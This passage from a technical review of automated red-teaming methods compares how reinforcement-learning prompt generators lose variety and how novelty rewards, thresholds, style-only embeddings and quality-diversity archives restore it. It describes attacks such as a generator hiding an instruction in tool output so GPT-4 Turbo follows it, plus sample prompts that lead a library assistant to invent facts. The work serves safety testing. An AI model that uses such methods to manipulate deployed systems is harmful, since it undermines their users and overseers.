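The KL formula also provides an argument against this conclusion. If the optimum at an intermediate β is a mixture, a generator that collapses at that β has failed to find the optimum. The problem is then in the training process, and a better algorithm might restore variety without a new reward.

The argument is especially strong for pass-or-fail scores. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model. This is the reference model with all its failures removed and the relative frequencies of its successes unchanged. Dymetman also calculates which β corresponds to a desired success rate μ:

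$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \log\frac{1-A}{A}$$

where A is the reference model's success rate. A generator that starts at 4% could reach 90% with β at about 0.19. If training found this optimum exactly, every successful strategy would keep its original share of the successes.

Real training appears to reduce the spread by more than this. In Tava's second experiment, removing the failures alone would have reduced the spread by no more than about 30%, but two of the three generators lost nearly half of theirs. The comparison is rough because the generators also began to write longer prompts.

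In a cleaner example, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model with three billion parameters to produce either 1 or 2 at random, giving full reward for either number in the correct format. A perfectly trained model would have kept the two numbers in their original ratio. But across a range of β values, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed onto a single number. Most settled on 1, which the model was more likely to produce before training. The runs that settled on 2 are harder to attribute to the objective, because at its optimum the more likely of two equally rewarded answers stays more likely.

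Chance in sampling can cause such a collapse, as in the simulation by Lochab and colleagues, but Dymetman shows that it can also happen without chance. His model generated strings of three symbols from an alphabet of three. A string succeeded if its first and last symbols matched, as they do in nine of the 27 possible strings. The model chose each symbol based only on the previous one, so its choice of the last symbol could not depend directly on the first.

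Dymetman calculated every update exactly instead of estimating it from samples. At a β of 0.2, the model wrote one of three strings, each a single symbol repeated, 97% of the time. At 0.1, it wrote just one of them 97% of the time. The filtered model would have given about 49% to the other six successful strings. This limited model can easily succeed by repeating a symbol, but it cannot reproduce the full mixture.

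Training from the reference model still collapsed at low β even after Dymetman removed the memory limit so that the model could represent the full mixture. He treats the account as a qualitative prediction about language models, because a tiny example can't show how strong the effect is in a large model.

Explanations for the loss of variety differ. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising an average score, an effect that the KL penalty only counteracts. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead attributes it to the direction of the KL divergence that training implicitly minimises, which reinforces the first good solution found. The objective is clearly the cause when scores differ and β is small, as in the last row of the library table. When successful prompts all score the same, the evidence suggests that training is the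 cause.

A reward that depends on the other prompts in the group could help in both cases. Suppose that 12 of 16 attempts use idea A, four use idea B, and all succeed. The scores are equal, so neither idea has an advantage. If each prompt loses half a point multiplied by the share of the group that uses the same idea, prompts with A score 0.625 and those with B score 0.875. The next update then favours B. The gap between the deductions shrinks as the shares become equal and grows again if either idea starts to dominate. A fixed entropy bonus or KL penalty doesn't identify the overused idea in this way.

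### Correcting scores without comparing ideas

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that does not measure similarity at all. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), adjusts the score of every prompt above a quality threshold:

$$\bar r(x) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Here z is a successful prompt used as an anchor. Prompts that the reference model rarely generates score higher, by exactly the amount that makes all successful prompts equally likely at the optimum. In the library example with β at 0.1, the score for invented books falls from 0.6 to about 0.54, and the two successful types each have a share of just under 48%.

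MARA made the two numbers nearly equally common in many runs of the 1-or-2 test, so variety does not always require a reward for being different from other outputs. During training, MARA picks its anchor from the current batch but uses it only to set the scale.

Prompts are harder to balance than single numbers, because the same idea can be worded in many ways. If a fictional framing has a million successful wordings and a leading question has a thousand, making every successful wording equally likely gives the fictional framing 99.9% of the output. Balancing ideas requires a way to recognise when two wordings express the same idea.

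Results from a test on creative questions are consistent with this concern. Compared with the same algorithm without the correction, MARA raised an n-gram measure of variety from 0.51 to 0.54 with the usual KL penalty and to 0.57 with the reversed one. Variety in embedding space hardly changed, from 0.192 to 0.186 and 0.193 respectively, and stayed below the untrained model's 0.220. The number of functionally distinct answers rose more clearly, from 3.9 to 4.1 and 4.6, although each figure had an uncertainty of about 0.25. The method evidently increased some kinds of variety, but it has not been shown to preserve a range of red-teaming strategies.

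### Penalising similarity and rewarding novelty

A deduction can still encourage variety if it depends on other prompts. Let s be a prompt's similarity to earlier prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer could subtract λs from the prompt's reward or add a novelty bonus of λ(1 − s). The reward is higher by λ for every prompt with the bonus, so both methods produce the same ranking and optimum. In group-relative training, the difference disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group mean. Hong and colleagues write their novelty rewards as negative similarity scores.

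Whether the term applies to failed prompts has a larger effect. The following example uses a weight of 1, with a judge's score of 1 for success and 0 for failure:

| Prompt | Similarity | Penalty for all | Bonus for all | Penalty on success only | Bonus on success only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near copy that succeeds | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| New question that succeeds | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
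| Scrambled text that fails | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

When the term applies to every prompt, the near copy's reward is only 0.2 higher than the scrambled text's, whether the developer writes the term as a penalty or a bonus. If the term's weight rises above 1.25, the scrambled text gets the higher reward, so the reward favours unusual prompts that expose no misbehaviour.

Giving the bonus only to successful prompts solves this problem, because a failed prompt then gains nothing from being novel. Applying the penalty only to successful prompts does not, since a heavily penalised success can score below a failure, which scores zero. The two versions are no longer equivalent because the constant λ is now added only to successes. Even so, they differ only in the basic reward for success, and a developer could turn the penalty version into the bonus version by raising that reward by λ.

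### Giving the generator different instructions

A developer could also get variety by giving the generator a different goal or strategy each time and keeping the original reward. For the library assistant, the developer might request a leading question in one instruction and a question about a book that doesn't exist in another. The KL optimum applies separately to each instruction, so the generator could settle on one prompt for each and still produce a varied collection.

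But varying the instructions helps only if different prompts get high rewards under different instructions. If the judge rewards any failure by the library assistant, the generator can ignore the instruction and ask about Sunday hours every time. Hong and colleagues gave their generator random combinations of three example instructions from public datasets, but the version without novelty rewards still tended to repeat itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a generator that likewise used crime fiction for many different goals, and changing the goal changed the subject of the prompt more than the approach.

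Checking that each prompt follows its assigned strategy could prevent this. Bullwinkel and colleagues include this check in their prompt score. They suggest training with several strategy instructions as a possible remedy, but did not try it. If it worked, it would provide variety without comparing prompts with each other. The range of prompts would still depend on the strategies developers thought to include, and the prompts written for each strategy could become as repetitive as before.

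## Rewards for differing from earlier prompts

A novelty reward scores each new prompt by comparing it with others. Researchers have compared it with everything the generator has written so far, only the closest of those prompts, the generator's other attempts at the same goal, or only its past successes. They have also compared the target model's responses. The choice of comparison matters because the generator tends to learn whatever kind of difference is easiest to produce.

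### A memory of every earlier prompt

Curiosity-driven red teaming, the method of Hong and colleagues, adapts an older idea from reinforcement learning, in which a program earns extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It adds an entropy bonus and two novelty rewards to the basic objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x|z) + \lambda_1 B_{\text{BLEU}}(x) + \lambda_2 B_{\cos}(x)\Big]$$

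The two rewards are negative similarity scores:

$$B_{\text{BLEU}}(x) = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=2}^{5}\text{BLEU}_n(x, \mathcal{X}), \qquad B_{\cos}(x) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x' \in \mathcal{X}}\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(x')\|}$$

Here 𝒳 contains every prompt the generator has written since training began, whether or not it worked, and φ is a sentence encoder. The paper writes both terms as sums but describes them as lying between 0 and 1, which fits averages. Both novelty rewards have a weight of 1.

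Suppose the generator for the library assistant has already asked about Sunday hours. Leaving out the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, three possible next prompts might earn these rewards:

| Next prompt | Judge's score | N-gram overlap | Average cosine similarity | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sunday question again | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| A new question about fines | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
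| Scrambled text that fails | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.15 |

The new question gets a higher total reward than the old one, even though the judge gives it a lower score. The generator is not given the list of earlier prompts. The list affects its training only through the reward, which falls when the generator keeps producing the same wording.

The scrambled text also scores higher than the repeated question, because prompts that fail still earn the novelty rewards. The gibberish penalty that Hong and colleagues used in their instruction-following tests corrects this. If the classifier gives the scrambled text a gibberish probability of 0.95, the text's total reward falls to −1.1.

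In the film-review test described earlier, the curiosity method drew about as many toxic continuations as ordinary reinforcement learning, and its prompts were much more varied in wording and meaning. Against two models that follow instructions, a small GPT-2 and the seven-billion-parameter Dolly, it found more prompts that succeeded than any of its rivals, and its prompts were more varied. Hong and colleagues suggest that successful prompts are harder to find in this setting, so a generator that explores more widely finds more of them.

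The gap was largest in longer runs of 120,000 prompts against the chat model Vicuna-7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The curiosity method produced about 50,000 distinct prompts whose responses scored above 0.9 for toxicity, while the other methods produced about 500. Ordinary reinforcement learning was also erratic. Four runs against the OpenAI model that differed only in random seed produced 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 such prompts. Two of the runs found prompts that worked and repeated them, while the other two kept producing varied prompts, few of which worked.

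The count of 50,000 overstates the number of different ideas, because two prompts count as distinct even if they differ by only one character. The comparison still shows clearly when a rival method has collapsed, as when 120,000 prompts yield only a few dozen distinct successes.

Hong and colleagues trained generators on the film-review task with different combinations of the three terms to compare their effects. The n-gram reward raised variety in meaning as well as in wording, the cosine reward also helped, and all three terms together gave the most varied prompts with a similar success rate. A reward for new wording could produce new meanings because the generator could add at most ten tokens to each review, and it is hard to change most of the n-grams in so short a text without changing what it says. A longer prompt leaves more room to reword one idea, as happened in Tava's experiments,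 where 3-gram distance stayed level while embedding distance fell.

Another limit is that different prompts can expose the same weakness. In the printed examples from Dolly, the curiosity-trained generator sometimes wrote unfinished sentences, which Dolly tended to continue instead of treating as instructions. This is a real weakness, but many different unfinished sentences expose it.

### Rewarding varied responses

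Hong and colleagues attribute the response-variety reward in their comparison to *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023). In the version they tested, the generator gets a higher reward when the responses in a batch are further apart in embedding space. It could achieve this while repeating nearly the same question.

Against Vicuna, this method drew a higher share of toxic responses than the curiosity method did, but most of its prompts were identical. On Dolly, the curiosity method's prompts drew more varied responses than this method's did, although the curiosity method's reward did not compare responses.

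Hong and colleagues explain that the response reward is calculated only from the current batch, so the generator can draw the same set of responses in every batch without losing reward. The two methods therefore differ both in what they compare and in how much of the run they cover, and the experiment doesn't show which difference matters more. A reward for varied responses that covered the whole run might have done better.

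### Judge errors among the successes

Meta trained Llama 2 7B Chat on human preferences to avoid toxic output, and Meta's own evaluation, using a standard set of prompts, found no toxic responses. Hong and colleagues report that their small GPT-2 generator produced 196 prompts that drew toxic responses from the model.

The examples they print don't support such a strong description. In one, the prompt asks how to find out whether a cat is a good friend. Llama's polite reply is that cats can't be friends with humans because cats are not sentient, and the toxicity classifier gives this reply a 0.99 probability of being toxic. Two other replies are that dogs and cats cannot live in the same house (0.91) and that college football is not a real activity (0.51). Most of the replies are confused but courteous, though a few are arguably demeaning, such as one stating that a Chinese cook has no personal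 life or experiences.

Llama was instructed to point out when a question made no sense, which helps explain the pattern. The generator's odd questions seem to have triggered this behaviour even when they were sensible. The classifier was trained on implicit hate speech, in which saying that a group lacks an ability is often an insult, so it may have treated statements about what cats and children cannot do as insults too. If so, the generator found a real fault in Llama, its readiness to deny obvious facts, and a fault in the classifier, but not the toxicity that the experiment was designed to find.

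Some of the prompts are also barely coherent, despite the gibberish penalty. One rambles about the best men in Spain and then repeats "in any way" until it reaches the length limit.

Hong and colleagues checked their main judge, a different classifier, on Dolly's responses. Its scores correlated strongly with those of two other toxicity classifiers (0.95 and 0.92), but classifiers with similar training can make the same mistakes. They also had GPT-4 label 3,000 responses from each method. According to the paper's table of agreements, GPT-4 labelled as toxic only 53% of the responses that the judge had flagged, even though its instructions defined toxicity to include anything that might make someone uncomfortable. The paper reports a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.94, but those figures match the two models' agreement on harmless responses.

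Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people to spend five minutes each trying to provoke Llama. None of the 100 prompts they wrote drew a response that scored above 0.5, which the researchers take as evidence of the strength of automated testing. The sample is too small to support this conclusion. If the generator wrote 40,000 prompts, as in the other instruction-following experiments, its 196 successes amount to about one in 200. At that rate, a hundred prompts would all fail about 60% of the time.

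A novelty reward may make such errors more likely to appear. Ordinary reinforcement learning can exploit one mistake by the judge thousands of times, whereas a generator that must keep changing its prompts will trigger many different mistakes. The resulting collection looks both successful and varied.

### Why the average over all history misleads

The cosine reward compares a new prompt with the average of everything written before, and this average reacts very slowly. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, worked out by how much. Suppose a prompt has an average similarity of s to the t prompts in the history. If the generator writes the same prompt again, its average similarity rises by

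$$\frac{t\,s + 1}{t + 1} - s = \frac{1 - s}{t + 1}$$

If an unusual question has an average similarity of 0.1 to 10,000 earlier prompts, repeating it once lowers its reward by only 0.00009. A thousand copies raise the average similarity only to 0.18. The generator can therefore find one outlier and keep writing prompts close to it.

The average has another weakness, which follows from the formula. If every embedding has length 1, the average similarity between a prompt and the history equals the dot product of the prompt's embedding with the mean of all the earlier embeddings:

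$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x_i) = \phi(x)\cdot\bar\phi, \qquad \bar\phi = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\phi(x_i)$$

The reward thus reduces all earlier prompts to a single point and pushes every new prompt away from it. It can't distinguish between an empty region far from that point and one that already holds several hundred prompts. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, the curiosity method's prompts mostly drifted in one direction.

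The n-gram reward doesn't have this problem with exact copies, because a single match gives a BLEU score of 1, however long the history. But if the generator rewords its outlier, the n-gram overlap is low and the average similarity barely changes, so neither term penalises the repetition much.

Zhao and colleagues replace the average over all history with an average over the k most similar earlier prompts, a set they write as N_k(x):

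$$B_{\text{near}}(x) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x' \in N_k(x)}\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(x')\|}$$

They set k to 16. Once the generator has written the unusual question 16 times, all the nearest neighbours of a new copy are identical to it, and the reward falls to its minimum of −1. Close paraphrases have nearly the same effect. To earn the reward again, the generator must write questions in a part of the space where it has written few before.

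### A threshold for harm

Zhao and colleagues also object to maximising the judge's score. A developer gains little from preferring a response that scores 0.96 to one that scores 0.83, especially as the score often reflects the classifier's confidence rather than the severity of the harm. They therefore ask only that the average score reach a threshold τ, and use the remaining freedom for variety:

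$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[B(x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\big] \ge \tau$$

B stands for all the other rewards: the KL penalty, the entropy bonus, the n-gram reward and the nearest-neighbour reward. In training, the constraint on the score becomes a term λ(R(y) − τ) with an adjustable weight λ. The weight rises when the average score falls below τ, so that success matters more, and falls once the average is high enough, so that variety dominates. A similar constraint keeps the prompts free of gibberish.

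The constraint applies to the average score, so individual prompts may still fail. If half the prompts score 1 and half score 0, they satisfy a threshold of 0.5. The measured success rates followed the thresholds closely, at 87%, 69% and 49% for thresholds of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. A developer can therefore choose a success rate in advance, but at the lowest threshold about half the prompts elicit no misbehaviour.

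The average score kept swinging above and below the threshold during training. Zhao and colleagues consider this useful because each swing includes a period when success counts for less, which lets the generator leave a region it has exhausted.

For their main comparison, both the generator and the target model were copies of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each run produced 512,000 prompts, and each method had three runs. Since weaker optimisation can itself preserve variety, they lowered the weight of the harm score in the curiosity method until its success rates roughly matched their own:

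| Method | Success rate | One minus Self-BLEU | Embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity, harm weight 1 | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.076 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity, harm weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.084 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity, harm weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.083 |
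| Threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

The Vendi score estimates how many completely different texts would be as varied as the sample. The values here seem to be shares of a sample of 1,000, so 0.110 would correspond to about 110 different texts and 0.076 to about 76. The table's version uses sentence embeddings.

Both methods produce far more varied prompts than ordinary reinforcement learning. Their average embedding distances are nearly the same at high success (0.36 and 0.38, with uncertainties of 0.02 and 0.01), while their Vendi scores differ more clearly. This is consistent with the earlier point that an average over pairs can hide a lot of duplication.

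Further runs suggest that the threshold contributes more than the nearest neighbours do. With a threshold of 0.7 and the old method of comparing each prompt with all earlier ones, the Vendi score was 0.117. Comparing with only the 16 nearest neighbours raised it to 0.123, a difference within the uncertainty. The curiosity method scored 0.084 at a similar success rate. But adding the neighbour reward to the curiosity method raised its score from 0.083 to 0.102, at a success rate between 44% and 48%.

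In the same runs, the version that compared each prompt with all earlier prompts had the highest average embedding distance (0.41, against 0.39 for the version that used 16 neighbours), because it was trained to increase nearly the same quantity. It was worse on the other three measures of variety, so reporting only average embedding distance would have made it look the best.

Some curiosity-trained prompts also join several words with hyphens into one long string. If the n-gram program splits text at spaces, each such string counts as a new word, which makes it easy to reduce overlap without a new idea. Zhao and colleagues used BLEU to measure how closely the generated prompts resembled a public collection of harmful questions. The untrained generator scored 0.17, their own method between 0.05 and 0.07, the curiosity method about 0.04, and ordinary reinforcement learning 0.02. A novelty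 reward evidently doesn't make the prompts resemble human writing again.

### Fixed weights and harder targets

Hong and colleagues found that a weight of 1 worked best for both novelty rewards, probably because those rewards have the same range as the judge's score. They used the same weights throughout but warned that the best values may depend on the model and task. If the weight is too high, novelty dominates the objective.

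That balance shifts when the target model becomes harder to provoke. Suppose the judge scores a successful prompt 0.9 and a failed one 0. If only one prompt in a hundred succeeds, the judge's score adds less than 0.01 to the average reward, while novelty can change it by several tenths. The generator then learns to write novel prompts before it learns to write successful ones. Zhao and colleagues saw the curiosity method's success rate drop sharply when they replaced the GPT-2 target with Llama 2 or Llama 3 chat models and kept the default weights. With their adjustable weight, the success rate stayed higher and the prompts were more varied.

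In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity term helped in one configuration and caused training to collapse in another, so a good result in one configuration is weak evidence that the same term will work elsewhere.

Classifier errors make it harder to compare the methods on well-defended models, because some of the apparent successes are refusals. Among the printed examples, the classifier gives a toxicity score of 79% to a Llama reply that politely declines to define an insult, and 83% to one that declines to provide pictures of cats on a beach. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the prompts for both, but the examples from the other methods include similarly harmless replies.

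Zhao and colleagues expected a threshold to reduce this problem because it weakens the incentive to keep raising the score. They rescored the responses with a classifier that was not used in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning lost much of its measured success, and their method held up better than the curiosity method at comparable success rates. However, the main text and the appendix name different classifiers for this test, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret.

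Novelty rewards can add variety only within the range of faults that the judge detects. With Llama Guard 2 as the judge, a classifier that covers more kinds of harm, the threshold method produced prompts about computer security, a subject absent from its earlier runs. The other methods produced no prompts on that subject with either judge.

### Separating tactics from subject

Beutel and colleagues first have a language model produce a long list of goals, which are things the target model should not do, along with the yes-or-no questions described earlier. The language model either writes the goals itself or derives them from an existing collection of test conversations. The generator then receives one goal at a time with an example prompt. The examples rarely work, but they are varied, and a reward for staying close to the example keeps the generator's first attempt from drifting towards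 a universal template.

This produced prompts on many subjects that still followed the same pattern, such as a request for a satirical newspaper article. Beutel and colleagues therefore had the generator make five attempts at each goal in training. After each attempt it learns whether it succeeded and receives a request for something new. From the second attempt on, it earns a reward for being unlike the most similar of its own earlier attempts:

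$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t < T}\ \text{sim}\big(\phi(p_t), \phi(p_T)\big)$$

Here p_T is the current attempt and p_t is an earlier one. The formula uses the closest match instead of an average, so a single near copy removes the reward.

Ordinary embeddings mix tactics with subject matter. Imagine an encoder with only four coordinates, for opening hours, fines, leading questions and role-play. Three prompts might have these embeddings:

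| Prompt | Hours | Fines | Leading question | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading question about hours | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Role-play about hours | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Leading question about fines | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

The two prompts about hours have a cosine similarity of 0.64, although their tactics differ. The two leading questions have a similarity of only 0.36. A generator would therefore earn more of this reward by changing the subject than by changing the tactic, and changing the subject might take it away from the goal. Removing the first two coordinates lowers the similarity of the two prompts about hours to 0 and raises that of the two leading questions to 1.

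Real encoders don't have a separate coordinate for each subject, so Beutel and colleagues estimate which directions carry it. They take the embeddings of the example prompts for all the goals in a batch and use a standard matrix method, QR decomposition, to find a set of perpendicular directions that span them. With those directions as the columns of a matrix Q, the part of an embedding that remains is

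$$\phi_{\text{style}}(p) = \phi(p) - QQ^{\top}\phi(p)$$

They then apply the diversity reward to this remainder. The separation is approximate, because any phrasing the example prompts share is removed along with the subject. A larger batch also removes more directions, and if it had as many independent goals as the encoder has dimensions, nothing would be left to compare.

The rewards for success, closeness to the example, diversity and length are multiplied instead of added, so a failed prompt can't earn much by being new. This avoids the problem with scrambled text in the library example. The length term is there because the generator had made its prompts look different by simply adding arbitrary text.

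Beutel and colleagues trained generators about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. In their test on unsafe content, each generator made ten attempts at each of 654 new goals. Apart from the untrained generator, the figures are averages over three training runs:

| Method | Embedding distance | Style distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
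| Curiosity rewards | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Goals and examples, one attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Several attempts, full embedding | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Several attempts, style only | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Each version of the reward did best on the measure closest to it, so the ranking again depended on the choice of measure. But both versions with several attempts beat the curiosity rewards on both measures. Beutel and colleagues read the prompts and thought those from the curiosity rewards looked fairly uniform despite their scores.

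The curiosity result is inconclusive. Its success rate had an uncertainty of 42 percentage points over the three runs, and Beutel and colleagues compared each prompt only with those in the last ten batches, whereas the original method compares it with all earlier prompts. They also report large differences between runs of their own methods.

A more serious problem is that the generators mostly ignored the varied goals. They learned to satisfy the general moderation classifier, which supplied half of the success score, rather than the question specific to each goal. Success on the specific question alone was 15% for the method with one attempt and 3% for those with several. In single runs with separate components, the reward for staying close to the example increased variety much more than the specific question did. Varied goals helped mainly because they came with varied examples.

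The goals had more influence in a second test, where the specific question was the only measure of success. The generator had to hide an irrelevant instruction in the output of a software tool so that GPT-4 Turbo would follow it. The trained generators' success rates ranged from 32% to 42%. Their average embedding distances were all about 0.20, close to the untrained generator's 0.23. Style distance was 0.56 with one attempt, 0.50 with several attempts and the full embedding, and 0.62 with the style reward, but the first two figures had uncertainties of about 0.15.

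In the printed examples where the goal was to slip in a geography question, the generator trained on single attempts wrote the same sentence on its first and tenth tries. The one with the style reward changed its wording, but also added a meaningless exclamation at the end. The reward counted this filler as a difference in style, despite the length penalty.

### Penalising resemblance to past successes

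A developer who wants many different faults may not care whether a prompt resembles one that failed. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, compare each newly successful prompt only with a pool of earlier successes. They use the same two kinds of similarity as the curiosity method, n-gram overlap s_B and average cosine similarity s_C, but put each through an exponential function:

$$P(x) = w_B\big(e^{k\,s_B(x)} - 1\big) + w_C\big(e^{k\,s_C(x)} - 1\big), \qquad k = \ln\tfrac{11}{6} \approx 0.61$$

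The prompt's reward falls by P(x). The weights w_B and w_C set the importance of the two terms. The paper puts negative similarities into this formula, which would reward resemblance, but its text clearly describes a penalty.

The exponential is meant to penalise close copies more than proportionally, but with this k the effect is mild. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.35 at a similarity of 0.5 and 0.83 at a similarity of 1. A linear penalty with the same maximum would be 0.42 at 0.5. Raising the similarity from 0.9 to 1 adds about 1.6 times as much to the penalty as raising it from 0.1 to 0.2.

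Ignoring failures helps when successes are rare, because a generator can try several small variations on a promising idea without the failed ones reducing its reward. Once one succeeds, further versions earn less. But the cosine term is still an average over the whole pool, so it reacts slowly, as Zhao and colleagues identified. If the pool holds 10,000 successes, one more copy barely changes the average, and applying an exponential to that average doesn't make it react faster, so only the n-gram term responds to a copy immediately.

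Tan and colleagues use the penalty in a system that trains the prompt generator, the target model and the judge in turn. The generator starts with 200 harmful requests and nine techniques for rewriting them, which give 1,800 different instructions. The system also rewards the generator for keeping the meaning of the original request and for succeeding against several target models from different developers.

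Over 16 rounds of training, the success rate of the largest generator, with 14 billion parameters, rose from 22% to 68% against Qwen3-8B, from 60% to 90% against a Llama model adapted by Nvidia, and from 13% to 32% against a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Tan and colleagues report that the generator's output remained highly diverse. The nine techniques could have contributed to that diversity, as could the use of several target models, since a template that works on one model may fail on another. The result alone therefore doesn't show that the exponential penalty maintained diversity.

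## Archives of varied prompts and sampling in proportion to reward

A novelty reward competes with the reward for success, so developers have to balance the two. They also have to choose a measure of distance that the generator can't easily exploit. Two other approaches make variety part of the main goal. Quality-diversity search looks for the best prompt of each kind. Generative flow networks train a generator to write each prompt with probability proportional to its reward, so it also produces good prompts that aren't the best.

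### The best prompt of each kind

Quality-diversity search comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program repeatedly alters existing solutions and keeps the better ones. The designers first choose features that sort prompts into cells, such as subject and style. The search then tries to maximise the sum of the best scores:

$$\text{QD-score} = \sum_{z}\ \max_{x:\,d(x)=z} r(x)$$

Here d(x) is the cell to which prompt x belongs, r(x) is the judge's score, and an empty cell counts as zero. A second prompt in a cell adds only the amount by which it outscores the first. Under the basic objective, a generator that always asks about Sunday hours can reach the maximum average of 0.9. In this sum, its copies together add only 0.9. A question about fines that scores 0.6 adds its full score because it fills a new cell.

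*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) adapted MAP-Elites for red teaming. MAP-Elites, an algorithm from 2015, keeps the best solution found for each cell in an archive. Rainbow Teaming uses a language model with fixed weights, called the mutator, to rewrite prompts from the archive rather than training a prompt generator.

An archive for the library assistant might have two faults and two styles:

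| | Leading question | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | "You're open until nine on Sundays, aren't you?" The assistant wrongly agrees. | Empty |
| Invented books | Empty | "Play a librarian and recommend a sea story." The assistant names a real book. |

One update has six steps:

1. The program picks a stored prompt at random, here the Sunday question.
2. It picks a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose prompts are weak. Here it picks role-play about invented books.
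3. The mutator rewrites the prompt once for each feature. It first changes the subject: "You have *The Copper Orchard*, don't you?" (No such book exists.) It then changes the style: "Play a librarian who has just found *The Copper Orchard*. Which shelf was it on?"
4. A filter discards the new prompt if its BLEU score against the original prompt is too high. These two share almost no wording, so the new prompt passes.
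5. The target model responds, and invents a shelf number.
6. The judge compares this response with the one that the cell's current prompt drew. The new response is more faulty, so the new prompt takes the cell.

The Sunday question stays in its own cell and can be the starting point for other prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues have the judge compare two responses because once a prompt reaches the maximum of a numerical scale, the judge can't score a better one higher.

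The main grid had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten styles. After 2,000 updates, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts succeeded against each of two Llama chat models, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, as judged by GPT-4. The method did worse when it ignored stored prompts or altered each prompt only within its own cell, which suggests that a prompt that works in one cell is a useful starting point for another.

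### Full grids and real variety

Although the method was designed to produce varied prompts, its grid was not enough without the BLEU filter. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became more alike (Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79) because the search reused effective ones in many cells.

One reason is that the program assigns the labels in advance. For example, it instructs the mutator to write a role-play prompt and files the result under role-play without checking it. Samvelyan and colleagues prefer this because classifiers make mistakes and an unguided mutator may miss whole categories. One of their two measures of success, the classifier Llama Guard, does require the response to match the assigned risk category, but neither measure checks the style.

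The choice of judge also affects the results. In a test on 100 specific harmful behaviours, Llama Guard classified 66 prompts as successful, covering 41 behaviours, while the benchmark's own classifier classified eight as successful, covering seven behaviours. In a separate test on computer security, the automatic evaluation marked every prompt as successful, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94%.

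Coverage, the share of cells that contain a prompt, is a poor substitute for success. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, used MAP-Elites with a grid of 625 cells. One axis was how indirectly a prompt makes its request, and the other was how much authority the writer claims. A language model placed each prompt on both axes, and two others scored the harm in the response. Each search used 15,000 queries:

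| Target model | Cells filled | Filled cells with harm above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63% | 370 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36% | 146 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 72% | 0 |

The search covered most of the grid for GPT-5-Mini but found no response above the harm threshold. On GPT-OSS-20B, a rival method that repeatedly refines prompts based on the target model's replies filled 63% of the cells, but only 73 cells were above the threshold. Ranking these results by coverage alone would put them in nearly the wrong order.

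### Categories as a training reward

Wang and colleagues combine the grid with a trained generator. Their method, Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming, gives the generator a risk category c and a style s, and rewards it for succeeding in that particular way:

$$r(c,s,x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,p(c\,|\,x,y)\;p(s\,|\,x)\;r(x,y)\,\big]$$

The three factors are the probability that the prompt and response belong to the requested category, the probability that the prompt has the requested style, and the harm score. The formula multiplies them, so a prompt has to score well on all three.

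Suppose the library generator must write a role-play prompt about an invented book. A prompt that follows these instructions, with probabilities of 0.9 for category and 0.9 for style and a harm score of 0.8, earns a reward of 0.65. If the generator writes another prompt about Sunday hours, the harm score may be 0.9, but the probabilities of 0.02 for category and 0.05 for style reduce the reward to 0.0009. The generator therefore can't earn the full reward if it ignores its instructions.

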